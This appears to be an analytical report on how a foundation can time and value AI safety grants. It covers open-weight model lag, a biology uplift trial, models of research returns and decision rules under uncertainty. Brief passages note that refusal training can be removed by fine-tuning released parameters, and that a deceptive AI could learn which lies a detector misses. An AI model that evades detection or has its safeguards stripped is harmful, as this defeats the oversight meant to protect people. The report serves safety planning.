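Suppose the adviser thinks that within three years of the capability's first appearance there is an 80% chance of an open release that includes it, a 40% chance that someone copies it cheaply, a 20% chance that stolen parameters spread, and a 10% chance that training from scratch falls to $1 million. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four stay closed is

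0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.086

or about 9%. A three-year grant that began on the day the capability appeared would probably finish too late, even though the formula by itself gave the foundation four to six years. These inputs are invented, and the routes are not really independent. A government strict enough to prevent open release might also improve security against theft, for example, so the true chance of a long wait is somewhat higher than 9%. But the result depends mainly on open release, for which there are measurements.

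### How far open-weight models lag behind

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that since January 2023 the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of three months. Its update, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both lags are near the bottom of the 3-to-12-month range in the Singapore Consensus.

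For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag for that day is the time since then. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch counts the leading model as clearly better only if the open-weight model has less than a 5% chance of being the better one. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

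Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic has released. If a dangerous capability first appeared in one of these models, its adaptation buffer has already begun and will be longer than a comparison of public models would suggest. People outside the company can't use the extra months unless Anthropic tells them about the capability.

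An average over many benchmarks is also only a rough guide to any one dangerous capability. Open-weight developers might reach that capability sooner than the index suggests if they happen to train on the relevant material, or much later if they filter that material out, as the biology team hopes.

Large open-weight models need expensive computers to run, which further delays their wide use after release, though apparently not for long. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models roughly as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. An adviser could therefore expect a capability to reach any company able to rent a few servers about half a year after it first appears publicly, and to reach home computers within about a year.

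### Why a safe version may come later

A safe system has to do everything the dangerous one does and meet a further requirement, so it cannot be ready first. If the safety method already exists and only adds to the price, the delay is modest. A safe version that costs 50% more becomes affordable ln(1.5)/ln(g) years after the unsafe one, which is about four months at threefold a year and three months at sixfold, similar to the open-weight lag. If nobody has found a method that works, the safe version will not be available at any price until someone finds one.

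Careless or malicious users can skip the requirement, and falling costs increase the number of people who can do so. Suppose each group with the capability independently has a 1% chance of using it without safeguards. With 5 such groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 5%. With 500, it is over 99%. Even a very good record among the leading developers would not help much with that many groups.

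Safeguards on an open-weight model are also easy to remove. A developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and a user who has the parameters can undo this by briefly training it on examples in which it complies. The biology team's method should be harder to undo, because training a model to comply doesn't give it knowledge it never had. The user would also have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That takes more skill and money, though it will get cheaper too.

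In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general argument that cheap hardware lets people use computing power to make up for not understanding how intelligence works. They can use brute-force methods, such as generating huge numbers of candidate designs and keeping whatever works. Bostrom worried that systems made this way would be messier and harder to control than carefully engineered ones. Cheap hardware would also lower the skill needed to build a powerful system.

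The argument has held up fairly well. Developers train today's models by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and interpretability researchers exist because nobody designed the result by hand. The argument fits the latest period less well, since Kaplan credits algorithms more than hardware for recent gains. But better algorithms don't necessarily mean better understanding, because a team can discover that a training method works without knowing what the model learned from it.

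Cheap computing also helps safety researchers, since AI agents like those Chen and colleagues used can try more fixes for the same money. Large developers usually reach a capability first, so they can apply a safety method before anyone else has the capability, provided the method is ready. The unsafe version comes first when costs fall faster than safety research progresses, which is likely for difficult problems but not certain.

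### What an attacker needs besides a model

Causing a catastrophe takes more than a cheap model. A biological attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, can obtain the materials and equipment, and has enough practical skill to complete a long series of laboratory steps. The best evidence about skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

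The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI models. The other half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

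Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 55% of the other group. But the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

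With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded, that range implies a success rate of about 5% to 16% with AI. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. So the trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a doubling.

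Tests done on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. An adviser who relied only on such tests would set the deadline for biological misuse too early, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

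On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when the trial began, scores 147, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. Anyone can now download a model with more general ability than those the participants used, though the index does not measure laboratory skill in particular. A funder would probably learn more about this deadline from repeating the trial with current models than from any refinement of the cost formula. The funder would still learn little about obtaining materials, because the participants found theirs in the laboratory's stores, while an attacker would have to buy them. Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects against such purchases however good the models become.

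When a capability becomes cheap, defenders can use it too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design. Having a stronger model is also less of an advantage once the weaker one is good enough to do the harm, since further improvement may not help the defender much.

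The adviser should therefore set separate deadlines for biological and computer misuse. A biological attack requires physical work, which adds time after the capability becomes cheap, perhaps a lot, but defence is hard once an attack succeeds. Defence against computer attacks is more promising, but an attacker needs little more than the model and an internet connection, so a method against this kind of misuse has to be ready by the model's open release at the latest.

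## Estimating what extra research buys when a problem's difficulty is unknown

Once the adviser has a deadline, they can fairly easily estimate how much research the field will do before then, but it is much harder to estimate how much a problem needs. For example, the interpretability team wants to help tell whether a very capable AI system is deceiving its overseers. A small group might solve that problem in a few years, or it might need more work than any scientific project in history. An adviser who can't narrow that range can still roughly estimate how much extra research would help.

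### The threshold model

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the value of extra research in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In his model, every problem has a difficulty D. Researchers solve the problem completely when their total effort reaches D, and gain nothing before then. The model is meant for cases where the adviser doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, it applies if the adviser gives no range from X to 10X more than a 30% chance of containing D.

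Suppose the adviser thinks D is between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and finds each tenfold band in that range equally likely. There are four bands, so each gets 25%, which passes the test. This is a log-uniform belief, because the logarithm of D is equally likely to fall anywhere between ln x and ln y, where x and y are the ends of the range. The chance of success by effort z is then the share of that interval that z has covered:

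P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

For 3,000 researcher-years this is ln(30)/ln(10,000), or 3.40/9.21, which is about 37%. Every doubling of effort adds ln 2 to the numerator, which adds 7.5 percentage points. But each doubling takes twice as many additional researcher-years as the one before.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success if the problem is solvable | Chance if there is a 60% chance that it is solvable |
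|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 22% |
| 6,000 | 44% | 27% |
| 12,000 | 52% | 31% |

The second row is roughly where the field stood at the end of 2025, if all technical safety work counts towards this one problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, and that number had grown by about 21% a year. When a field grows at a steady rate, its total effort so far is roughly this year's effort divided by the growth rate, which here is 600/0.21, or about 2,900 person-years. A commenter on the analysis suspected that it missed a third to a half of the people. If it missed half, the total is nearly 6,000, but the chance of success changes by only 7.5 percentage points.

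### What failure so far implies

The 37% is what an adviser should have thought before anyone started. Researchers have since done the work without solving the problem, so D must be more than 3,000. The chance of success from one more unit of effort changes accordingly:

before allowing for the failure: 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

after allowing for it: 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

With z at 3,000, another 100 researcher-years would have a 0.36% chance of solving the problem by the first formula and 0.57% by the second. The second figure is higher because it accounts for the failure so far. The adviser was sure that D was at most 1,000,000, so the same total probability now covers a shorter range. The second formula also omits the lower limit x, so the adviser only has to guess the upper limit y. A bad guess has only a limited effect, since raising y tenfold to 10 million would lower the 0.57% to 0.41%.

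In an earlier paper, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post *New Paper*, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a different belief for people who know nothing about a problem's scale, a Pareto distribution. After effort z has failed, the chance that the problem is still unsolved when total effort reaches a larger amount Z is (z/Z)^α. One more unit of effort has an α/z chance of success, where a smaller α means a harder problem.

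The two formulas have the same shape, with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. In the example, 1/ln(y/z) is 1/5.81, or 0.17. The next doubling, from 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years, then has a 12% chance of success under the log-uniform belief and 11% under the Pareto. The gap is much larger by 1,000,000 researcher-years, when success is certain under the log-uniform belief but the Pareto leaves a 37% chance that the problem is still unsolved. That certainty comes entirely from the upper limit the adviser chose, so the log-uniform formula is a poor guide near that limit.

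α is hard to estimate, but the history of mathematical conjectures gives some evidence. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that well-known conjectures were solved at a steady rate, with half still open after 117 years, so about 0.6% of the open ones were solved each year. If we assume that mathematical effort grew by 3% a year over the period, α would be 0.006/0.03, or 0.2, and each doubling of effort would solve about 13% of the remaining conjectures. This is close to the 12% in the example, though the agreement is partly luck. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures mainly because somebody solved them. The data also stop in 2020, before AI systems began proving famous conjectures.

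### Problems that may be impossible

Both formulas assume that a solution exists. If the adviser thinks the probability of that is p, the value of the work is p times what it would otherwise be, as in the last column of the table.

It matters when the adviser formed the estimate of p. Someone who gave 60% before any work began should be less hopeful after 3,000 researcher-years without success, because failure is what an impossible problem would produce. By Bayes' rule the figure falls to

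0.6 × 0.63 / (1 − 0.22) = 0.49

and the next doubling has a 0.49 × 12%, or about 6%, chance of success. If 60% is the adviser's view today, it already takes the failure into account, and the answer is 7%. Cotton-Barratt recommends the second approach: make the best estimate from what is known now and multiply by it. Either way, the adviser must not count the same failure twice.

There is little agreement on what p should be for alignment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of making advanced AI broadly safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that the general problem has no solution because people's values conflict and change, partly because of AI, so there is no fixed target to align a system with. He also cites proofs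 that, even with a fixed target, no general procedure can check whether any given system will meet it in every situation.

Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable, and that his proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular system is hard to check. p therefore depends mostly on how an applicant defines the problem. A team that promises to certify any AI system in any situation should get a p near zero, while one that promises to detect most deception in one family of models could get 0.8 or more. The adviser also has to ask how much of the danger the narrower result would remove.

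### Why neglected problems look attractive

Both marginal formulas divide by z, the effort already spent, so the first researchers on a problem have much better odds of solving it than later ones. For example, suppose people have spent only 200 researcher-years on a second problem, which might need as many as 10 million, ten times the maximum for the deception problem. An extra researcher-year is still about eight times as likely to solve the second problem, because 1/(200 × 10.8) is about eight times 1/(3,000 × 5.81).

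Cotton-Barratt connects this with the three things many philanthropic funders look at when they choose a cause. If B is the benefit of a solution, the value of extra effort is

B × (1/z) × p/ln(y/z)

The three terms correspond to the problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability usually varies least, because the logarithm shrinks even very large differences in difficulty. But it can still fall to almost zero if p does, and people may have neglected a problem because they examined it and saw no way to make progress. In the comparison above, the neglected problem loses its advantage if its p is less than an eighth of the other's. An adviser should therefore find out why nobody is working on a problem before counting neglect in its favour.

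For a problem that the world will probably solve eventually, extra money mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of this by using the field's yearly spending in place of z. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. The return is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22 for each dollar.

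### What one grant buys before a deadline

Safety research is different because a solution that comes after the deadline may be worth little. Its value therefore depends on the total effort by the deadline, most of which will come from other people. If the field keeps growing at 21% a year, it will add about 4,000 researcher-years between 2026 and the end of 2029, bringing the total from 3,000 to about 7,000. The chance that this is enough is ln(7,000/3,000)/5.81, or 15%, which falls to 9% if p is 0.6 today.

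A $5 million grant buys 20 researcher-years at an assumed $250,000 each. It raises the chance of success by

0.6 × 20 / (7,000 × 5.81) = 0.0003

or 0.03 percentage points. An adviser who put today's total of 3,000 into the formula would get more than twice as much, by ignoring everyone else's work over the next four years.

Even with a 1 in 3,400 chance of making the difference, the grant can be worth funding because the stakes are large. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. If solving the problem would remove a 1% risk of everyone dying, the grant is worth about $30 to each person, or $3 billion to a country of 100 million, which is 600 times the grant's cost. However, the same calculation would justify almost any research with a real chance of helping, so it supports spending more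 on safety but doesn't show which team to fund.

Using AI agents as researchers could change the inputs a lot. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each agent and $150 an hour for each human researcher. If an agent's hour were as useful as a person's, the foundation could buy about 37 times as much work, and its grant would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of success. Most of this advantage disappears once everyone else uses agents too, because z also grows, but the field's overall chance of success would still be much higher. However, an agent's hour may be far less useful on a problem where nobody can score the answer.

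### From one problem to a whole field

A funder often supports a field with many problems in it. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic at this level too, so each doubling of a field's total resources produces about the same amount of progress. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" as in Moore's law, to mean an observed regularity.

Cotton-Barratt's theoretical argument assumes that a field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single problem matters far more than the rest. For example, a field might have 100 equally valuable problems, the first needing 1 unit of effort and each of the others 5% more than the one before. Researchers who take the easiest first will have solved 66 after 500 units, 80 after 1,000 and 94 after 2,000, so each doubling of effort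 adds 14. If they can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, they will have solved 58 after 1,000 units and 81 after 2,000. Returns then diminish more slowly, because effort concentrates on fewer problems as the others are solved. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since most fields find new questions as they grow.

Evidence for logarithmic returns comes from several fields. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern. Production costs also tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles, which fits logarithmic returns if firms learn in proportion to how much they make and each improvement multiplies the effect of the others.

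This is decent evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. Rescher's result depends on who decides which discoveries are first-rate, and drug approvals may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so it doubled when the field quadrupled. AI safety is probably still a young field. If a field grows by 21% a year, the number of important advances it makes each year stays constant under the logarithmic law but rises by about 10% a year under the square-root rule.

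An adviser could in principle settle this from the field's past progress. In medicine, Cotton-Barratt supposes that research grows by 3% a year and adds 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy each year, so a 3% increase in total research adds 0.6 months. AI safety has no agreed measure like life expectancy, and benchmark scores are too closely tied to general ability to serve as one. The assumption that no problem matters far more than the rest is also doubtful. If detecting deception matters more than everything else together, the adviser should return to the threshold model for that problem.

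### When success comes by degrees

The threshold model assigns no value to partial success, which is what most safety research so far has produced. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, AI agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Neither result solves alignment, but both versions are presumably safer than a model with no such training.

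*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead models safety knowledge as lowering the hazard gradually, with each additional fixed amount of knowledge halving it. If the hazard starts at 4% a month, the first halving removes 2 percentage points and the second removes 1, so early research lowers the hazard most, but later research still lowers it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model in which half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety, so quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

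Jones also assumes that risk falls smoothly with spending, but only to a level that no amount of money can reduce. He starts with a 1% risk, half of which research could remove, and assumes that spending a year's entire economic output would halve the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to about 0.67%. The half that research cannot remove has much the same effect as the chance that a problem is impossible.

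All these curves use assumed numbers. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, and Jones tries a very wide range of values. The choice between a threshold and a smooth curve should depend on the danger. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests prevents some harm, but a lie detector that misses half the lies may prevent none if the system being tested can learn which lies get through. A smooth curve therefore suits the biology team's work, while the interpretability team's hardest problem is closer to a threshold.

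### Knowing something about the difficulty

Advisers usually know more than the log-uniform belief implies, and may know that some of the work is unavoidable. Suppose that any solution to the deception problem needs 5,000 researcher-years of routine testing, on top of the unknown part. The field then has no chance of success in the first 5,000 researcher-years, and its chance by 6,000 is 25%, down from 44% without the testing requirement. Extra effort is wasted if the field's total stops at 5,000 but unusually valuable if the total goes a little higher, so the adviser needs to know whether other funders will carry on. In the opposite case, a slow method is sure to work after a known amount of work, and research is useful only if it finds a method that takes less.

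Researchers may also be able to see that no solution is close. For example, nobody expects another $100 to produce a working fusion reactor today. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which forecasts AI progress from the effort put into it, shows how a forecaster can rule out success for the next six years, say, and remain ignorant about what follows. Ruling out early success hardly changes the value of research when there is no deadline, because work done now still brings the eventual solution nearer, but it can eliminate that value when there is one. If experts are right that the deception problem needs at least 10,000 researcher-years, a field that reaches 7,000 by the end of 2029 will not solve it by then, even with the foundation's 20 extra researcher-years. An adviser who gives the experts an 80% chance of being right should cut the estimated benefit by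 about four fifths.

The model also assumes that people recognise a solution when they have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a real solution by the deadline and, if there isn't one, a 10% chance that researchers accept a false one. The chance that an accepted solution is false would then be more than a third. Some of the grant may be better spent on checking results than on producing more.

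### Work that has to happen in order

These formulas treat 10 people working for a century the same as 1,000 people working for a year. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. If a method needs eight rounds of experiments, each lasting five months and depending on the results of the last, it takes 40 months, and a three-year grant ends before the final round does. Hiring more people might shorten each round, but the rounds would still have to run one after another. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow AI agents doing research too. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short, but some serious failures may appear only in tasks that last for days.

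Gan's model has a similar limit, since a developer can't devote more than all of its computing power to safety. In his main scenario, the most advanced model is about 57 times as hazardous as the rules allow, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even with all the developer's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, but with any such limit, extra money stops helping at some point before the deadline.

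The adviser can allow for this by estimating separately whether the steps would fit in the time available. If only half of the possible solutions to the deception problem could complete all their experiments by the end of 2029, the field's 9% chance of success falls to between 4% and 5%. A larger grant would not recover the difference, though starting the slowest experiments first might recover some of it.

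## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are weak

By this stage the adviser has probabilities for whether each method works, when it could be ready and how much extra research would help, but many of them are informed guesses. Two advisers with the same guesses can still give different advice if they use different decision rules. The best-known rules are expected value, maximin and minimax regret.

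Suppose the foundation joins a government and several other funders, and together they pay for most safety research. One foundation's grant barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, but this group's choice could change it a lot. The group could fund familiar methods, such as better versions of today's training and monitoring. It could fund new methods, in case the familiar ones fail on stronger systems. Or it could fund delay and defences, to slow dangerous development and protect society if no safety method is ready. The adviser's estimates, invented for this example, give each plan's chance of avoiding catastrophe in three possible states of the world.

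| Plan | Familiar methods suffice | New methods are needed | Nothing is ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar methods | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| New methods | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Delay and defences | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| *Probability of the state* | *0.5* | *0.3* | *0.2* |

Whatever rule the adviser uses, they should first drop any dominated plan. A plan is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, the adviser would drop a plan with chances of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, because the delay and defences plan does better in every state. None of the three plans in the table dominates another. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that once dominated plans are removed, there is no single best way to choose, only reasonable ways, because the best plan differs from state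 to state.

### Expected value

The expected value of a plan is its result in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

familiar methods: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.53

new methods: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.47

delay and defences: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.50

So the group should fund familiar methods, even if it is averse to risk. The example has only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so the plan most likely to avoid catastrophe ranks first however bad the group thinks a catastrophe would be. The group can reject this conclusion only if it distrusts the probabilities.

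The main theoretical argument for expected value comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if they had assigned probabilities and were maximising expected value (strictly, expected utility). Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, conclude that any rule which implies no probabilities will sometimes break an axiom that seems reasonable. They add that some assumptions behind these theorems fit large planning decisions poorly.

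The practical objection is that the answer can depend on differences in probability that nobody can estimate. If the adviser moves ten points of probability from "familiar methods suffice" to "nothing is ready in time", the expected values become 0.45, 0.42 and 0.47, and delay and defences ranks first. Moving just over six points is enough to change the order. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend.

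Treating all the states as equally likely doesn't help, because the ranking can then change with how the adviser divides up the states, without any new evidence. With three states, the scores are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45, which puts delay and defences first. But the adviser could equally split "familiar methods suffice" into two states, one where training is enough and one where it also needs monitoring. With four equally likely states, familiar methods scores 0.53 and delay and defences 0.50.

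### Maximin

Maximin needs no probabilities. The adviser finds each plan's worst result and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. The worst results here are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35, so the group should fund delay and defences.

In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses when this is sensible, starting from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Sunstein notes that the argument is close to trivial if caution sacrifices almost nothing. In the example, however, choosing delay and defences lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 65% if familiar methods would have sufficed. The group cares about those 25 percentage points as much as any others, so the second condition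 fails.

Maximin also ignores evidence unless it rules out a state. Suppose new results make the adviser 98% sure that familiar methods suffice, with 1% on each of the other states. Familiar methods would then have an 89% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 64% for delay and defences, but an adviser using maximin would still recommend delay and defences. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this reason, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

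Defenders of maximin can reply that nobody has a figure like 98%. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the rule only when the chooser has no probabilities to start from. The reply is fair in that situation, but safety advisers usually have some information about how likely the methods are to work.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best plan in that state. The best results in the three states are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.35, so the regrets are as follows.

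| Plan | Familiar methods suffice | New methods are needed | Nothing is ready in time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar methods | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| New methods | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Delay and defences | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |

Delay and defences also ranks first under minimax regret, this time because it is never more than 25 points worse than the best choice in any state. Manski favours this rule because the largest regret measures how much the chooser could lose by not knowing the true state.

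The two rules give different answers when every plan does badly in one state. Suppose the defences are weak, so that the third row of the original table reads 0.50, 0.20 and 0.11. Maximin still selects that plan because it is one percentage point better in the worst state. Minimax regret rules it out because its largest regret rises to 0.40. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn between 0 and 1. Choosing by the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by regret to 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so in this simple setting choosing by regret, without using probabilities, added only 0.004 to the average cost.

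Planners use minimax regret for flood defences and electricity supply, and some models of AI development use it to choose fixed safety rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy. The study takes policies that are each optimal under one model, calculates how much worse each would do under the other models (its regret), and chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. Minimax regret suits fields like climate policy and AI safety, which have several defensible models and no agreed way to rank them.

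However, the choice can depend on a plan that the group would reject. Suppose a team offers a fourth plan, which puts all the money into the single most promising familiar method, with chances of 0.97, 0.05 and 0.05. Its largest regret is 0.45, so the group would not choose it. But the best result in the first state is now 0.97, which raises the largest regret of delay and defences to 0.32. The largest regret of familiar methods stays at 0.30, so that plan is now recommended. The statistician Herman Chernoff described this in 1954 and thought it a very serious defect. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that the defect matters only if it lowers welfare, and that it never forces the chooser to accept a dominated plan.

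Manski's reply is reasonable for one person deciding alone. It is weaker for a funder that invites proposals, because an applicant who understood the rule could submit a reckless second proposal to help the first. An adviser who uses regret should therefore settle the list of serious plans before calculating regret, and check whether removing any losing plan changes the winner.

### Using a range of probabilities

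An adviser rarely has to choose between trusting 0.2 exactly and throwing it away. Let q be the chance that nothing is ready in time, and keep the chance that new methods are needed at 0.3. The expected values of the two leading plans are then

familiar methods: 0.69 − 0.8q

delay and defences: 0.56 − 0.3q

and they are equal when q is 0.26. An adviser who thinks q is somewhere between 10% and 20% can recommend familiar methods without being any more precise. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even if nobody can say where in the range the benefits fall.

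If the range is 10% to 40%, it includes the break-even point, so expected value gives no single answer. The adviser can then apply the other rules to the range, as Anderson and Zachary suggest for maximin. At the pessimistic end, delay and defences gives 0.44 and familiar methods gives 0.37, so delay and defences is the cautious choice. The plans are nearly equal on regret, since familiar methods is at most 7 points worse than the best plan, and delay and defences is at most 8 points worse.

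This is usually the best way to treat weak probabilities, because it uses what the adviser knows without claiming more. It also shows the group how much the disagreement matters. If the range crosses the break-even point only slightly, the group has little to lose whichever option it chooses, but a wide range is a reason to look for better evidence before committing.

### When to pay for tests before committing

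If the group could learn the true state first, it would choose the best plan for that state. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.67

Without learning anything, the group can do no better than 0.53, so perfect information is worth 0.67 − 0.53 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. No test can be worth more than that. If the time or money needed to get even a perfect answer would lose the group more than 14 points, it should commit now.

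Learning for certain whether familiar methods suffice would be worth 9.5 points, about two thirds of the maximum, while learning for certain whether anything will be ready in time would be worth 5.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the group could spend six months trying familiar methods on a company's strongest unreleased model. If familiar methods suffice, they pass 80% of the time, and otherwise they pass 30% of the time. There is a 55% chance of a pass, after which the group would fund familiar methods and have a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe. After a failure it would fund delay and defences and have a 42% chance. Overall,

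0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.57

so the test is worth about 4 points. If it uses up money that would otherwise have raised every chance in the table by one point, the group still gains 3. But if losing six months lowers every chance by five points, the group should choose a plan now. It may also be able to avoid the choice by starting work that all the plans need while the test runs.

An adviser with the more pessimistic probabilities (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) would fund a different plan but would also value this test at about 4 points. So group members may find it easy to agree on a test even when they can't agree on a plan.

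The same idea works without probabilities. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), also by Manski, measures the value of learning by how far it lowers the smallest achievable maximum regret. In the example, this regret is 0.25 before the group learns whether familiar methods suffice. It falls to zero if the group learns that they do, and to at most 0.15, the largest regret from choosing delay and defences, if the group learns that they don't. Learning the answer therefore lowers it by at least 0.10.

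### Tiny chances of preventing enormous losses

Expected value can also lead to conclusions that many people find absurd when the stakes are very large. Nick Bostrom estimated that civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Suppose that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. The project would then save 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20, or 10^30, lives in expectation. Bostrom's own figure is 10^20, still more than ten billion times the number of people alive. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, notes that even committed utilitarians may find this troubling.

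Ignoring very small chances, though a natural response, has its own drawback. Imagine starting with a certain benefit and moving through a series of gambles, where each step makes the benefit ten times larger and multiplies its probability by 0.99. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 steps the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000, and further steps can make it as small as you like. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that every theory of how to choose in such cases has an unattractive implication. Under a reckless theory, every step is worth taking, so you should give up the certain benefit for an almost hopeless gamble. Under a timid theory, you should sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Any other theory violates transitivity, which requires that an option better than B must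 also be better than anything B beats.

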